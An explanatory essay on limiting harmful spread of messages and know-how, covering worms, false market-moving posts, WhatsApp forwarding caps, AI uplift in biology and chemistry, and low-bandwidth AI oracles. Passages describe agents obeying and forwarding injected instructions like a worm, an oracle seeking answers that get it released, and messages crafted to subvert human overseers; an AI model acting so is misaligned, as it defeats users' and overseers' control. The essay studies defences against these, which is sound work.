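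A limit on the size of CrowdStrike's file would have been useless, because the harm came from a specific value where earlier files had a wildcard. The file didn't copy itself, but CrowdStrike's delivery system sent it to millions of machines running the same software, which had enough privilege to crash the whole computer. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but CrowdStrike and its customers had to repair the others, at first by hand.

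CrowdStrike afterwards began to release such files in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger and larger groups, pausing before each step to look for problems. Staged release is hazard-agnostic, because engineers can see that machines are crashing without having predicted the cause. It limits how many recipients can be harmed before anyone notices. It works when a company controls its own deliveries and the fault shows up during the pause. Moore and colleagues describe a harder case, a worm that stops spreading after ten minutes and lies dormant on tens of thousands of machines until its author wants to use them.

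### Instructions that pass between AI agents

AI agents can also receive harmful instructions from one another. An agent gets its user's instructions as text, and it may also read text in emails, documents and messages from other agents, so it can mistake an instruction in a message for a legitimate one. If that instruction includes passing the message on, the message can spread like a worm, even if the software running the agents has no flaw of the kind that Slammer exploited.

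The growth model gives an idea of how this might go, but it can't supply the most important number, which is how often agents obey. Suppose, for illustration, that each affected agent sends the message to ten others per hour and one in five obeys and passes it on. Then $K$ is 2 per hour, close to the 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues measured for Code Red. The total limit proposed by Sellke and colleagues would be one divided by one fifth, or five messages per agent over several weeks, and an agent could hardly do anything useful under that limit.

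A throttle on new contacts would help against an agent that suddenly wrote to thousands of strangers. It would do little if the instruction travelled between agents that already work together, since the throttle doesn't delay messages to recent contacts. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 about worms that spread slowly this way, hidden in normal traffic. Agents can also reword a message before passing it on, so a filter for fixed text may miss it. To recognise every version, a filter would have to interpret the message's meaning, so it would fail the metering test.

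Unlike the database servers of 2003, agents can refuse instructions. Developers can train them to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. The smaller the share of agents that obey, the slower the spread, and if the share falls far enough, the outbreak dies out. But that share also depends on the wording of the message, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Many agents run on the same few AI models, so a wording that works on one agent is likely to work on many others. If a single company runs the model behind all of those agents, though, it can stop or correct them all at once, which nobody could do for the machines infected with Slammer.

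## A false news post and a limit on forwarding

People often act on a message from a source they trust before checking it. On 23 April 2013 someone gained access to the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The message was 71 characters long, less than a fifth the length of Slammer.

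The post went out at about 1:07 p.m. in New York. According to the Press Herald, the Dow Jones index of thirty large American companies lost 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes, while oil fell and gold rose. AP quickly announced that the report was false. The Trade, a magazine for the trading industry, reported that the index had returned to its earlier level four minutes after the fall.

### What moved the market

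AP's account had 1.9 million followers, according to Reason's *Hacked AP Twitter Feed Causes Brief Stock Market Slump* (2013). People reposted the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), which presents a mathematical model of how opinions spread among investors. The paper attributes the crash to the rapid reposting, to automated trading and to AP's reputation, which led investors to believe the post without verifying it. This explanation is plausible, but the paper uses it to motivate the model and does not present it as a measured result.

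Whether automated trading started the selling is disputed. Rogow (2013), a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote two weeks later in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that a program searching news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House" had set it off. He cited programmers and traders who suspected a fairly small firm, but regulators had not identified one. Fortune (2013) reported contrary evidence from Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex tracks market activity. He found that the first high-frequency trading firms (which trade by computer at very high speed) reacted 15 seconds after the post. Such programs usually respond within milliseconds, so people may have started the fall. A slow program at a small firm would fit both accounts. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic study of commentary on the event, concludes that causal claims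 are difficult because events moved so fast and the firms keep their algorithms secret.

Computers could also have deepened the fall without reading the post. A share price depends on the buy orders waiting in the market. Suppose those orders run from $100 down to $99 in ten-cent steps. Someone who sells a few shares normally gets $100. If trading firms cancel every order above $99, the same small sale goes through at $99, and the price has dropped 1% with hardly any selling. One trader said in The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) that high-frequency firms cancel their orders in response to this kind of news. Traders in bond futures also saw the gap between buying and selling prices widen sharply.

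### Paper losses and lasting harm

The fall wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the companies in the S&P 500 index, according to a Reuters estimate repeated by KQED, a Californian broadcaster. Such an estimate applies the fall in each company's share price to all its shares, including the great majority that nobody traded in those minutes. Investors who did not trade lost nothing. Someone who sold $10,000 worth of shares at the bottom and bought them back after the recovery lost about $100, and whoever traded with them gained about as much. The lasting effect was therefore mainly a transfer between traders, much smaller than the headline figure.

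Something similar happened in March 2026, when the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted that the Navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. The White House confirmed that this was false, and Wright deleted the post. US crude oil futures had briefly dropped by as much as 19%, and one fund tied to oil futures had lost $84 million in market value in about ten minutes, according to Newsbeast's *Το διαγραμμένο tweet που έφερε τα «πάνω κάτω» στις αγορές πετρελαίου*, a Greek report that relies on the Wall Street Journal. The post can't be credited with the whole swing, because Bitcoinist's *Iran Set To Deploy Mines, Oil Hits Highs* links the rebound partly to news that Iran was preparing to mine the strait.

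False messages can also do harm that no correction reverses, unlike a change in a market price, which can reverse within minutes of a denial. WhatsApp, a messaging app, first limited forwarding in July 2018 after rumours on the app led to a series of mob lynchings in India, according to Udayavani's *Whatsapp sees 70 percent drop in viral forwards after imposing limit* (2020).

### A picture of a broken bridge

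Neither the AP post nor Wright's involved AI. In December 2025, a picture that many people suspected was AI-generated stopped trains on one of Britain's main lines. The picture spread on social media after a small earthquake in north-west England, which 1News (2025) reported as magnitude 3.3. The picture appeared to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, learned of it at about 12:30 a.m. and stopped services over the bridge until staff had inspected it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. LBC reported delays to 32 passenger and freight services, some as far away as Scotland.

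The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) classes this as an AI incident, but *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, points out that nobody had verified where the image came from. The harm was fairly small. In a BBC report quoted by a forum user called defrost, the railway expert Tony Miles said the hoax affected very few passengers because most of the trains at that hour were freight and sleeper services. He thought sending out an inspection team was the bigger problem, since it could disrupt the team's work for days.

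A government minister, Lord Hendy, later explained in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff slow or stop trains, send someone to look, and check cameras, sensors and drivers' reports. This is sensible because a train on a broken bridge would be far worse than a delay, but it also lets anyone with a believable report stop a line. AI makes a believable picture easier to produce, though in this case a phone call might have been enough.

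Measured effects of AI-generated fakes on markets are harder to find. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which many observers thought was AI-generated, coincided with a 0.29% fall in the S&P 500. TRT World's *How fake image of Pentagon explosion sparked panic and a market meltdown* reported that the disturbance lasted about ten minutes or more. Three years later, Hilotin's *When fake news meets oil markets* still presented AI hoaxes in the oil market mainly as a growing threat.

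A Chinese case from 2026 suggests that a false article's length matters little to its effect. Police in Sichuan punished a man who had used an AI model to write an article of about 3,000 characters with invented claims about share-trading rules, including a stamp duty. He wanted advertising and other income from online traffic, according to 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report from the website of China's state news agency. The report mentions no effect on prices. His article was about forty times as long as the AP post, but he didn't have AP's name or its followers.

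### When a chain of forwarding dies out

One can limit how messages spread, though limiting their length would be useless here. A limit on contacts stops a worm like Slammer by lowering its reproduction number. For a message, this number, $R$, is the average number of new people each recipient passes it to.

Suppose one person starts with the message. On average that person passes it to $R$ others, who together pass it to $R^2$ more, and so on. The expected total, counting the first person, is

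$$S = 1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots$$

Multiplying every term by $R$ gives the same series without the leading 1, so $RS = S - 1$, and therefore

$$S = \frac{1}{1-R} \quad \text{if } R < 1.$$

The chain also has to end. The expected number of new recipients at step $n$ is $R^n$, and the chance that there is at least one can't be larger than the expected number. When $R$ is below 1, $R^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the chance that the message is still spreading does too. (If $R$ is exactly 1, a chain whose length varies by chance still ends, but the average total has no upper limit.)

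In an invented example, one recipient in ten forwards a rumour, always to as many chats as the app allows, and each chat brings in four people who haven't seen it. With a limit of five chats, $R$ is 0.1 × 5 × 4, or 2, and after ten steps the rumour has reached about 2,000 people on average. If the app lowers the limit to one chat, $R$ falls to 0.4. Each starting message then reaches 1.67 people on average, and the chance that the rumour is still spreading at the tenth step is at most about one in ten thousand.

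When $R$ is below 1, the expected reach of separate starting messages also adds up. If a thousand people start the rumour independently, it reaches about 1,670 people. A forwarding limit therefore does better than a byte limit on the addition test, and it passes the metering test because the app only has to count forwards and chats. The threshold is less secure because, besides the limit, $R$ also depends on how tempting the message is and how many people are in each chat. All the figures in this table are invented except the largest group size, which was WhatsApp's maximum in 2019.

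| Situation | Share who forward | Chats allowed | New people per chat | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Lower limit | 10% | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Lower limit, more alarming rumour | 50% | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Lower limit, groups of 256 | 10% | 1 | 255 | 25.5 |

If the limit is one chat and that chat has 255 new people in it, $R$ stays below 1 only if fewer than one recipient in 255 forwards the message. Many members of one group will have already seen the message in another, so the last row overstates $R$. Even so, no limit above zero keeps $R$ below 1 for every message.

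### What happened on WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts its users' messages end to end and can't read them, so a limit that ignores content suits it well. *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (Jee, 2020) describes the stated aim as slowing viral messages down to give the truth a chance to catch up. The company had already lowered its forwarding limit to five chats at a time, which reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide, according to Gadgets 360. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for "highly forwarded" messages, those already forwarded more than five times.

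Within about three weeks, the company announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). This is a large effect for such a simple change, but the figure is the company's own before-and-after comparison, made early in the coronavirus pandemic, when what people wanted to share was changing quickly. It covers all highly forwarded messages, true or false, and may miss some of the spread because users could still copy and paste a text into as many chats as they liked, as Gadgets 360 pointed out.

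We also can't tell from a fall of 70% whether $R$ dropped below 1. If $R$ fell from 2 to 1.57, the fifth step would add about 9.5 new recipients instead of 32, a fall of 70%, but the rumour would still be growing.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested the earlier limits by simulation. They joined 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and recorded who belonged to each group and how images moved between groups. In the simulation, one randomly chosen user sent a message. Members of any group that received it became "exposed", and each exposed person had some probability of forwarding it, to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

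The limits slowed the message but didn't stop it. With a limit of five, the message took about ten times as long to reach everyone according to the results section, or up to a hundred times as long according to the conclusion. A highly viral message still spread through the whole network quickly. When Melo and colleagues kept the limit at five and added realistic delays between forwards, the message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes under one set of assumptions. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%.

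The first result follows partly from how the model works. In its basic version people never lose interest, so someone may forward a message long after seeing it, and a limit does little more than delay the outcome. Melo and colleagues also tried a version in which people lose interest over time. A message that stayed interesting for 100 steps reached more than half the users, and shorter-lived ones reached fewer. A delay can therefore stop a message completely if people tire of it first, and in the real data 80% of images circulated for no more than two days. But they ran this version only with a limit of five, so it doesn't show how many more messages a tighter limit would have stopped. The study also predates the one-chat rule and covers only public groups, where strangers mix and messages travel easily, so it is better evidence about organised political campaigns than about rumours among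 families.

Slowing a false story helps most if people stop sharing it once they can learn that it is false. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, found that users of public groups in Brazil and India went on sharing false content widely after well-known fact-checkers had debunked it. They propose that WhatsApp flag such content without breaking its encryption. Flagging could work alongside a forwarding limit, but it protects only against stories that fact-checkers have already debunked.

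### Messages that need no forwarding

A forwarding limit lowers $R$, but the number of people a message reaches also depends on how many receive it directly. If a message starts with an audience of $A$ people, the expected total is $A/(1-R)$, which can't fall below $A$ even if nobody forwards anything. For the AP account, $A$ was up to 1.9 million. Banning reposts would have prevented the 4,000 made in the first minute, but the traders and programs that followed AP directly would still have seen the post.

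Broadcasters have the same advantage. In April 2025, a false claim that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs spread on the social network X. It reached many more people when the television channel CNBC put it in an on-screen banner and Reuters then repeated it, citing CNBC. Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power* (2026) reports that share prices surged, then fell back after the White House denied the story. CNBC reached all its viewers in one step, so a limit on forwarding between individuals would not have applied.

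AI gives people without a famous name another way to raise $A$. Melo and colleagues cite evidence that campaigns had already used automatic tools to flood WhatsApp groups with political messages. A language model could write a differently worded version of the same false story for each of a million recipients. The app would record a million new messages and no forwards. A limit on new contacts per account, like the throttle on worms, would help until the sender obtained more accounts.

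In the Lancaster case, the chain of forwards could have been very short, because the harm began when one organisation received the picture and followed its safety rules. Delaying the picture would not have reduced the disruption unless someone had checked the bridge in the meantime.

A limit that ignores content also slows true messages as much as false ones. During the pandemic, the one-chat rule would have applied to accurate health advice and forwarded corrections as well as to rumours. If the bridge at Lancaster had really been damaged, delaying the picture would have left trains running over it for longer.

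## AI help with dangerous biology and chemistry

The false posts and the picture of the bridge did harm because people believed them. A true message can also do harm, by giving someone knowledge they need for a dangerous project. An AI model that answers scientific questions could give such knowledge to anyone who asks. How much harm an answer makes possible depends mostly on what the recipient still lacks, and can't be judged from the answer's length.

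### Short details and long lists

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had each altered the virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. In December the board recommended that the journals leave out certain details. In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). In April the government agreed that both should appear in full (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*).

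The contested detail was very short. Kawaoka said the virus needed very few changes, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He thought the board had changed its mind because it better understood what the work meant for public health. Practical problems also mattered. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the journals had agreed in principle to the cuts if the government set up a mechanism for handling the removed material. But CTV News reported that export-control law would have made sharing the missing data impossible, and that one board member said the board would have preferred to keep the cuts. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board thought the details harmless.

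Those few lines might have saved a well-equipped flu laboratory a long search, but someone without a laboratory could have done nothing even with the full text of either paper. The US government has since focused on the experiments themselves. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes a July 2026 policy that limits federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or able to infect new hosts.

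The second episode involved a much longer output. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with software that a small company used to design medicines. The software normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers set it to favor toxic molecules instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the scores remained predictions, and many of the candidates may be harmless or impossible to produce.

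A chemist who obtained that list would still have to find out which entries work. Someone who already knew could identify the right entry with 16 yes-or-no answers, which are enough to distinguish $2^{16}$ = 65,536 entries. Those answers take up two bytes, and they would be more useful than the list itself to a chemist who had it, but meaningless to anyone else.

### The step that holds someone back

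Uplift is the increase in someone's chance of causing harm that comes from using an AI system. Suppose a project has $n$ necessary steps, and let $p_i$ be the chance that a person manages step $i$ after managing all the earlier ones. The chance of finishing is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If an AI system helps with step $j$ alone, raising its chance from $p_j$ to $p_j'$, the other factors cancel when we compare the chance of finishing before and after:

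$$\frac{P'}{P} = \frac{p_j'}{p_j} \le \frac{1}{p_j}.$$

The inequality holds because no probability can exceed 1. Help with the step can multiply a 10% chance of managing it by at most 10, and a 90% chance by at most 1.11. This limit does not depend on the length of the message.

In the invented example below, three people ask the same AI system for help with planning. None of them gets help with the other steps.

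| Person | Planning, before and after | Obtaining materials | Laboratory work | Chance of finishing, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled technician who plans badly | 10%, 90% | 50% | 60% | 3%, 27% | 9 times |
| Experienced scientist | 90%, 95% | 50% | 60% | 27%, 28.5% | 1.06 times |
| Beginner | 10%, 90% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.01%, 0.09% | 9 times |

The technician and the beginner both become nine times as likely to succeed, but the technician's chance rises by 24 percentage points and the beginner's by less than a tenth of a point. A ratio alone can therefore make uplift look alarming when the person is still almost certain to fail. The beginner's gain could still matter if enough people tried. Among 10,000 such beginners, expected successes would rise from one to nine.

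The model is crude because it ignores repeated attempts. A step with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance over ten independent attempts, so a patient person with plenty of supplies is more likely to succeed than the table suggests. A group can also give each step to whichever member is best at it. If the group is then weak at only one step, help with that step greatly raises its chance of success.

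### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had the use of an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. The tasks modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The main measure covered three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

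Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is weak evidence that either group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results for the separate tasks are slightly more favourable to AI. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. For producing the virus the figures were 18% and 12%, and for assembling DNA 16% and 18%. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62,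 so AI could have made success anything from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

If three steps each gained 1.42-fold, the whole chain would gain 2.9-fold. The same statistical model gave only a 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is probably because 1.42 is a prediction for new tasks of the same kind, whereas the core tasks included DNA assembly, where the AI group did slightly worse.

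Active Site describes the chance of completing the core tasks as the product of the chances for each task. But multiplying its success rates for each task gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the other group, well below the 5.2% and 6.6% who actually finished. People who managed one task were more likely to manage the others, and participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so each $p_i$ in the formula has to be the chance of managing a step after managing the earlier ones.

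Participants' total use of AI in the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. Heavier users were not reliably better at growing cells. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit, but it provides no evidence that the amount of text would be a good measure of uplift.

### Why the AI helped so little

Many experts had expected more. One of the trial's designers, writing for METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while beginners often can't. If so, the same answer may help a beginner less, even though the beginner has more to learn. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube the most helpful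 resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was part of the problem. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

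The success rates at the three successive stages were 55%, 88% and 41%, or 20% overall. If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. That is probably an overestimate, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique were failures of planning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

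Gains on computer-based tasks can be larger. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, discusses a study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions, raising their accuracy from about 5% to 17%. Those percentages differ by a factor of 3.4, so the published figure probably comes from a statistical model. Answering questions is only one step in a laboratory project, which could still fail at any of the others.

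No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work, according to METR, while companies often plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. The trial's results are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners competent, but much weaker evidence about current models.

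### People who already have a laboratory

The trial provides little evidence about experts. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Mythos 5 model. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

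This doesn't contradict the trial, because the card concerns a model about a year newer and people who already have equipment, money and trained staff. For them, planning or troubleshooting may be the only weak step, as it was for the technician in the example. But the statement is a company's judgment about its own product, and we can't separate the effect of the better model from that of the better-equipped user. METR's author wants trials with experts to begin soon, but expects them to be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

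Anthropic has responded partly by varying the safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. The form for general use, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that stop it doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. This is sensible when uplift depends on the recipient, but it doesn't cap a quantity. Someone still has to decide which tasks are dangerous and who may have the less restricted form.

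### Limits on materials and services

One response is to let the information flow and limit the things people need to use it. In the invented example, the technician's chance of finishing rose from 3% to 27%. If new controls cut the chance of obtaining materials from 50% to 5%, the chance of finishing would fall to 2.7%, slightly below where it began. The controls would work equally well if the advice came from a textbook or a colleague. The 2025 trial did not measure how strong this barrier is, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

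The reply works best for chemistry, where a limit on stocks also limits the number of possible deaths, as at Kletz's chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows each member state at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals on its lists, and only for permitted purposes such as medicine and research. Inspectors can weigh and add up these stocks. Many governments also require licences to export precursors, the ingredients for chemical weapons. These controls are looser because many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so a country can't eliminate them.

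The problem with software like Urbina's is that the lists can't include a molecule nobody has thought of. The drafters of the convention anticipated this. Their definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical, including a new one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount suited to that purpose. But an inspector has to judge the owner's purpose to apply the definition, so it fails the metering test.

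Because pathogens multiply, governments have focused instead on the companies that make DNA to order. These companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The US government issued voluntary guidance on this screening in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how one administration later made screening a condition of federal funding through an executive order, which a 2025 executive order overrode, leaving the rules uncertain.

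A policy of 5 November 2026 has settled the US federal rules on DNA screening for now. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who is buying, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

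The largest gap in the US rules on gene-synthesis screening is that they don't cover people who receive no federal money. A US Senate bill would require all gene-synthesis providers to screen (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The rules also apply only in the US, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt them to keep selling to American customers. Hopkins also describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

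Other gaps would remain even if every country had such a law. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, relays several experts' doubts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is not convinced that the minimum length separates safe orders from dangerous ones, and worries that customers could spread orders across suppliers. By the tests for a cap, the threshold is weak and the quantity isn't additive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, or ways of altering a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

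Screening DNA orders also depends on a list of known threats. Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this comparison becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. Matching text is not enough to recognise a new sequence as dangerous, because a computer would have to predict what the sequence does. Screening is therefore not hazard-agnostic, but it is still valuable because it acts on a physical product that a supplier can refuse to ship.

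Even advocates of screening don't expect it to stop everything. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the 2025 trial. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through, whereas an intrinsically safe circuit doesn't need such secrecy.

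Controls on materials and services probably work best against people who would have to buy what they need from a screened supplier. They do much less against a group that already has its own laboratory and stocks, and Anthropic thinks its unprotected model could significantly help that kind of group. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Extra hospital capacity would help in a pandemic whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker with an AI model.

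## An AI allowed to answer in only a few bits

A chemist with Urbina's list of 40,000 candidate molecules could find the right one with 16 yes-or-no answers. Five answers would still leave 1,250 candidates. This suggests capping the number of bits an AI may send, which is different from capping the length of its messages. An AI that chooses between two long books conveys at most one bit, while an AI that can send any eight bytes, about the length of a word, conveys up to 64. In general, a choice among $N$ messages conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

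### A list of permitted answers

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) look for designs that stay safe however intelligent the oracle is. They assume that the oracle would earn its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that could write anything would therefore choose such an answer.

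Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list that leaves out such answers. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. That length would be a threshold, like the minimum ignition energy of a gas, but no experiment has measured that length.

The oracle also needs a reward for choosing well. If the list contains $n$ companies and the question is which share price will do best next week, the reward can be $(n-r)/(n-1)$, where $r$ is the chosen company's eventual rank. The oracle then gets 1 for picking the best company and 0 for picking the worst. This wouldn't work for a list of research projects, because nobody learns how the unfunded projects would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project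 picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to the difference between their results.

An oracle that must choose its answer from a short list can still change events by answering. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing may choose words that make its own prediction come true. A fixed list removes that freedom, but naming a company may still raise its share price. In a toy model by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company that would have earned a profit of 6 earns 7.8 once the oracle publicly predicts 6, because investors and customers react. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions when the answer could make an unlikely outcome likely.

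Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system compares the answer with what happens, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. But the design doesn't limit what a malicious reader could do with a true answer.

### Small messages for human overseers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar limit to protect the people who supervise AI systems. In his scheme, many copies of an overseer answer a hard question together by breaking it into simpler ones. He worried about "attacks", messages that make an overseer stop cooperating honestly, such as a clever argument. Adding more copies wouldn't help, because they would all fall for the same argument. But if each overseer saw only messages from a small set, testers could search that set for attacks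 beforehand.

Christiano felt fairly safe with a set of $10^8$ possible messages (about 27 bits) and quite unsafe with $10^{30}$ (about 100 bits), but he wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^8$ two-word phrases, and $10^{30}$ corresponds to phrases of seven or eight words. These figures are one researcher's impressions, but they give an idea of how short the messages would have to be.

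He estimated that a tester who reads a new message every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, so reading 100 million would take 500 person-years. He also guessed that testers who looked for likely attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as testers who sampled at random, which would reduce the work to between half a person-year and 50 person-years. A large company could afford that. But the search would reveal only attacks that work on the testers and that someone notices.

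The scheme also reduces ability. A translator who can't see a whole sentence will translate it worse, and Christiano accepted that a group working this way might end up recommending a dictionary. Each overseer must have no memory of earlier messages, since a person who remembers a hundred small messages has in effect read a long one.

### Why $N$ messages can multiply harm by at most $N$

Suppose the AI may send one of $N$ messages. Let $h(m)$ be the expected harm if the recipients get message $m$ in the circumstances at the time, and let $c$ be the message the AI chooses. A machine that picked at random from the same list would cause an expected harm of

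$$H_{random} = \frac{h(1) + h(2) + \dots + h(N)}{N}.$$

The chosen message $c$ is one of those in the sum, and none of the other terms is negative, so the sum is at least $h(c)$. Therefore

$$h(c) \le N \times H_{random}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad h(c) \le 2^k \times H_{random}\ \text{ for a choice of } k \text{ bits}.$$

A random pick from the $N$ possible answers matches the AI's choice one time in $N$, so its expected harm is at least $1/N$ of the harm from the AI's choice. This holds in every circumstance, so it also holds on average across them.

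The proof assumes nothing about the AI's intelligence or goals, and it does not require a list of hazards. It also covers downstream amplification, because $h(m)$ includes the harm that results when people forward a message or machines obey it, whether the AI or the random machine sent the message. Copying an answer to a million people therefore leaves the factor $N$ unchanged, although it may greatly increase $H_{random}$.

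The proof needs two conditions. One is that harm is never negative. Suppose one of two messages would kill 100 people and the other would save 100. A random pick does zero harm on average, so the bound, which is twice that average, is also zero. But an AI that picks the deadly message kills 100. Counting a benefit as zero harm fixes this, because the random pick then kills 50 people on average and the bound is 100, which is correct.

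The other condition is that recipients respond to a given message in the same way whether the AI or the random machine chose it. People who know that a message came from a random machine will ignore it, so measuring $H_{random}$ with them would give a value that is far too low. $H_{random}$ should be the harm from a random message that recipients believe is the AI's considered answer.

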